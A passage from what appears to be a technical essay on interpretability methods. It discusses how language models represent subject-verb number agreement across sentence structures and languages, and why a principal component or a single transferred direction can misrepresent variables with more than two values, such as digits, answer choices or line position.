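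Part of the one-dimensional result is guaranteed because there are only two classes, and two averages always lie on a line. Shifting the singular and plural outputs along that line until their averages coincide gives every linear score the same average for both classes. But combinations of features can still contain information about number. Suppose another axis has the value +1 when the subject and the distractor have the same number and −1 when they differ. In a balanced dataset, its average is zero for both singular and plural subjects, so the difference of averages has no component along it. A later layer that also has access to the distractor's number could still use this axis to recover the subject's number.

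### Different sentence structures

A model could also represent number along a different direction in each type of sentence. Finlayson and colleagues found signs of separate mechanisms when they applied their swap to neurons instead of heads. When the subject came directly before the verb, the effects of the strongest neurons in GPT-2 kept growing towards the last layers. When anything separated the subject from the verb, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top.

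Finlayson and colleagues saw the same two patterns in Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, but only one in XLNet, which processes the words of its training sentences in many different orders. They suggest that this training makes XLNet less likely to learn a separate shortcut for adjacent words.

In Pythia-1b, the circuit that Yao and colleagues found on sentences with a prepositional phrase still worked well when the verb directly followed the subject, but much less well when the verb followed an adverb. In GPT-2, by contrast, sentences with an adverb showed the same pattern as those with a prepositional phrase. Both studies suggest that a direction found with one sentence structure should be tested on others, but neither compares number directions in a head's output across structures.

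The angle between two such directions would determine what PCA finds in a mixed dataset. Suppose two structures are equally common, have the same overall average, and have gaps d_1 and d_2 of equal length between their singular and plural averages. If φ is the angle between these gaps, the two principal components of the number signal hold the shares

(1 + cos φ)/2 and (1 − cos φ)/2

of its variance. At 60°, the larger share is 75%, and PC1 lies halfway between the two directions. Each structure still shows 87% of its full gap along PC1, so a plot would look convincing. At 90°, the shares are equal and PC1 could follow one structure while showing no gap for the other. At 120°, PC1 puts the plural sentences of one structure on the same side as the singular sentences of the other. Labelling the points by structure as well as by number would reveal this.

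The direction may also depend on the word the model has to predict. Lepori and colleagues also searched for the neurons that help GPT-2 Small choose between *themselves* and *himself* or *herself*. These were in the same attention block as the neurons for subject-verb agreement, and the same three heads seemed to matter most, but the two sets of neurons overlapped very little. The heads may therefore carry number for verbs and for pronouns along different directions. Alternatively, many sets of neurons might work, and the search happened to return two different ones.

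### The same heads in different languages

The flip of Spanish verbs in Gemma 2B showed a link between only two languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) compared agreement heads in 29 languages. In 24 of them, the verb changes with its subject in every contrast tested. In Danish, Norwegian, Swedish and Chinese it does not, and in English it changes only in the third-person singular. The models were BLOOM 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B.

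Gidi and colleagues prompted the models for verb forms with a fixed pattern, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", instead of ordinary sentences, and used a translation of this pattern for every language. For each model and language, they kept only verbs for which the model gave the correct form. For the languages with inflection, they also required the two competing forms to differ only in the last token. They then patched each head between prompts with different pronouns and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb form.

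This produced a list of head effects for each language. Within each model, Gidi and colleagues correlated the lists of every pair of inflecting languages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the effects are distributed over the heads in the same proportions. The average correlation was 0.59 over all contrasts. It was 0.56 in one direction and 0.54 in the other for *he* versus *they*, the contrast that changes only number. It was higher for *I* versus *you*, at 0.69 and 0.63, so number was not the most widely shared part of agreement.

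A correlation of 0.55 means that one language's pattern accounts for about 30% of the variance in another's. The standard deviation over language pairs was about 0.3, so some pairs were much more similar than others. Since most heads have little effect, a few strong heads can also determine much of the correlation.

Some English prompts need an inflected verb and others don't, so comparing them tests the role of inflection within a single language. In all six models, head effects in English were more similar to those in the inflecting languages when the prompt called for a third-person singular verb than when it didn't. The shared heads therefore seem to be used for inflection specifically, rather than for all prompts about verbs.

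Heads that mattered in two languages also attended to similar parts of the prompt. Gidi and colleagues measured how much attention went to the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and these profiles had an average similarity of about 0.93. In the inflecting languages, the strongest heads put about 29% of their attention on the pronoun and 69% on words other than the pronoun and the infinitive. This is another case where heads important for agreement do not attend mainly to the subject.

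These results don't show that the heads write number along the same direction in each language. The correlations use the absolute size of each effect, so a head that supports the correct verb in one language and opposes it in another counts as a match. A head could also use perpendicular directions for two languages. Ruling out these possibilities would require comparing the head's outputs across languages or transferring a direction from one language to another.

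### The same direction in different languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) transferred directions in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. Their study covers 15 languages and three grammatical phenomena, including subject-verb number agreement. For agreement, they used 12 languages: English, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian, Galician, Russian, Bulgarian and Farsi. The sentences followed the pattern of "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet".

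They used DAS to learn a one-dimensional subspace at each layer and sentence position in four models: mGPT, tiny-aya-base, and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. They worked in the residual stream, so the results don't show which heads supply the signal. To test transfer, they took a direction learned in one language and used it in another, swapping the activations' components along that direction between singular and plural sentences. The evaluation used 100 new sentence pairs.

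Directions for number transferred between languages at all three positions before the verb and in all four models. Their effect on the correct verbs was significantly larger than on unrelated words such as *dog* and *give*, and larger than on the other two grammatical phenomena. The English and Italian sentences are close translations, so a direction might have captured matching words instead of number. To check this, Boguraev and colleagues tested verbs that the search had not used, such as *has* and *have* instead of *is* and *are*, and found that the directions still transferred.

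Transfer was weaker between languages whose syntax differs more. Boguraev and colleagues measured the effect as a shift in verb preference, which fell by 0.58 at the subject, 0.56 at the preposition and 0.43 at the distractor for each additional standard deviation of syntactic distance. Similar languages also tend to share vocabulary and word pieces, and the study has too few languages to separate these influences. In mGPT, number tended to transfer more to and from languages with more typical syntax, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation between transfer and the amount of training text was only 0.23.

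Separate directions for each language, at moderate angles to one another, would produce this gradual decline. Suppose that in Italian both the gap between singular and plural activations and the response of later layers lie along one unit vector, and that the English direction is at an angle φ to it. A swap along the English direction captures a fraction cos φ of the gap, and later layers respond to a fraction cos φ of that change. The effect is therefore cos² φ times that of a swap along the Italian direction. This is a half at 45°, a quarter at 60° and 3% at 80°, which is still far more than a random direction would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions. Transfer above the level of a control therefore shows that two directions overlap, but not that they are the same.

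Steering is less sensitive to the angle φ, because the experimenter sets the size of the push and only one factor of cos φ remains. At 60°, a push along the English direction still has half the effect of an equal push along the Italian one, and doubling the push restores the full effect. So the English PC1 could flip Spanish verbs in Gemma 2B without pointing exactly along the Spanish number direction. PC1 of the Spanish outputs was available, and its cosine similarity with the English PC1 would have shown how close the two were.

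Boguraev and colleagues did not compare the effects of their DAS interventions with those of swapping the whole activation, so some of the effect within each language could go beyond what the model normally does. Transfer between languages makes it less plausible that the direction is purely artificial, but it could still be partly artificial because the languages pass through the same layers.

Apart from *be*, English present-tense verbs have a different form only in the third-person singular, so *I walk* and *they walk* use the same form. A head that only had to choose between *walk* and *walks* could therefore represent whether the subject is third-person singular instead of its number. The nouns in the Gemma and Pythia experiments are all third-person, so those experiments can't distinguish the two possibilities. Projecting the head's outputs for sentences with *I* as the subject onto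 the same direction would help. If they fell on the plural side, the direction would represent a verb form rather than grammatical number.

### Variables with more than two values

Some languages have more than two grammatical numbers. Arabic has a singular, a plural and a dual, which is used for exactly two things. Boguraev and colleagues mention this as a case where a direction from English might transfer badly and their method would not show why. The averages of three classes can lie on a line, for example with the dual in the middle, or form a triangle. If the triangle is equilateral and the classes are equally common, the variance between them is the same in every direction of its plane. PC1 would then capture only half of that variance, and it might separate the dual from the other two, or the singular from the plural with the dual in between.

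The averages of K classes can span up to K − 1 dimensions. Spanish has six present-tense forms, from *hablo* ("I speak") to *hablan* ("they speak"). If a head represented person and number independently, the three persons would take up two dimensions and number one. Its PC1 might then reflect the difference between *I* and *you* more than the difference between singular and plural.

Arithmetic provides a real example. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts with a few examples that all add the same unstated number. The model has to work out that number and add it to a new input. Three heads provide most of this ability, using a six-dimensional subspace. Four dimensions represent the units digit through waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and two represent the rough size of the number.

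PC1 alone would give a misleading picture of such a head. A wave that repeats every two numbers separates even from odd. If it had the largest variance, a plot of PC1 would show two clean groups, as it does for singular and plural subjects, and a reader might conclude that the head only signals whether the number is even. A wave that repeats every ten numbers places the digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The variance is the same in every direction in the plane of the circle, so PC1's direction within that plane would be arbitrary. If it ran through 0 and 5, the digits 1 and 9 would have the same score, as would 2 and 8, 3 and 7, and 4 and 6. The head would seem unable to distinguish the digits in each pair, although PC2 separates them.

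Choices between several answers can have the same effect. In a 2026 study of how persuasion changes a model's answers, the top three principal components of single decision heads held roughly 70% to 91% of the variance. PC1 must hold at least a third of that, or 23% to 30%, but it could hold far more. If a head treated four possible answers alike, their averages would form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the three components would hold equal shares. PC1 could then separate one answer from the other three, or two answers from the other two. Someone who saw only PC1 might mistake a choice among four answers for a choice between two.

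A curve is harder to notice, because PC1 can hold most of the variance and still distort the variable. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model has to start a new line before the text exceeds a fixed width, it represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve, and attention heads use that position to estimate how much space is left.

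Suppose the values of a countdown from 10 to 0 lie at equal distances along a semicircle. PC1 then runs parallel to the line between the two ends. It holds 81% of the variance and puts the values in the right order, but it distorts the distances between them. The step from 1 to 0 is only about a sixth as long on PC1 as a step in the middle, although the two are equally long on the curve. A reader who looked only at PC1 would conclude that the model hardly distinguishes the last step, which may be the one that matters most. Steering would go wrong too, because pushing the activation for 10 halfway along PC1 would leave it at the centre of the semicircle, as far from the activation for 5 as from those for 10 and 0.
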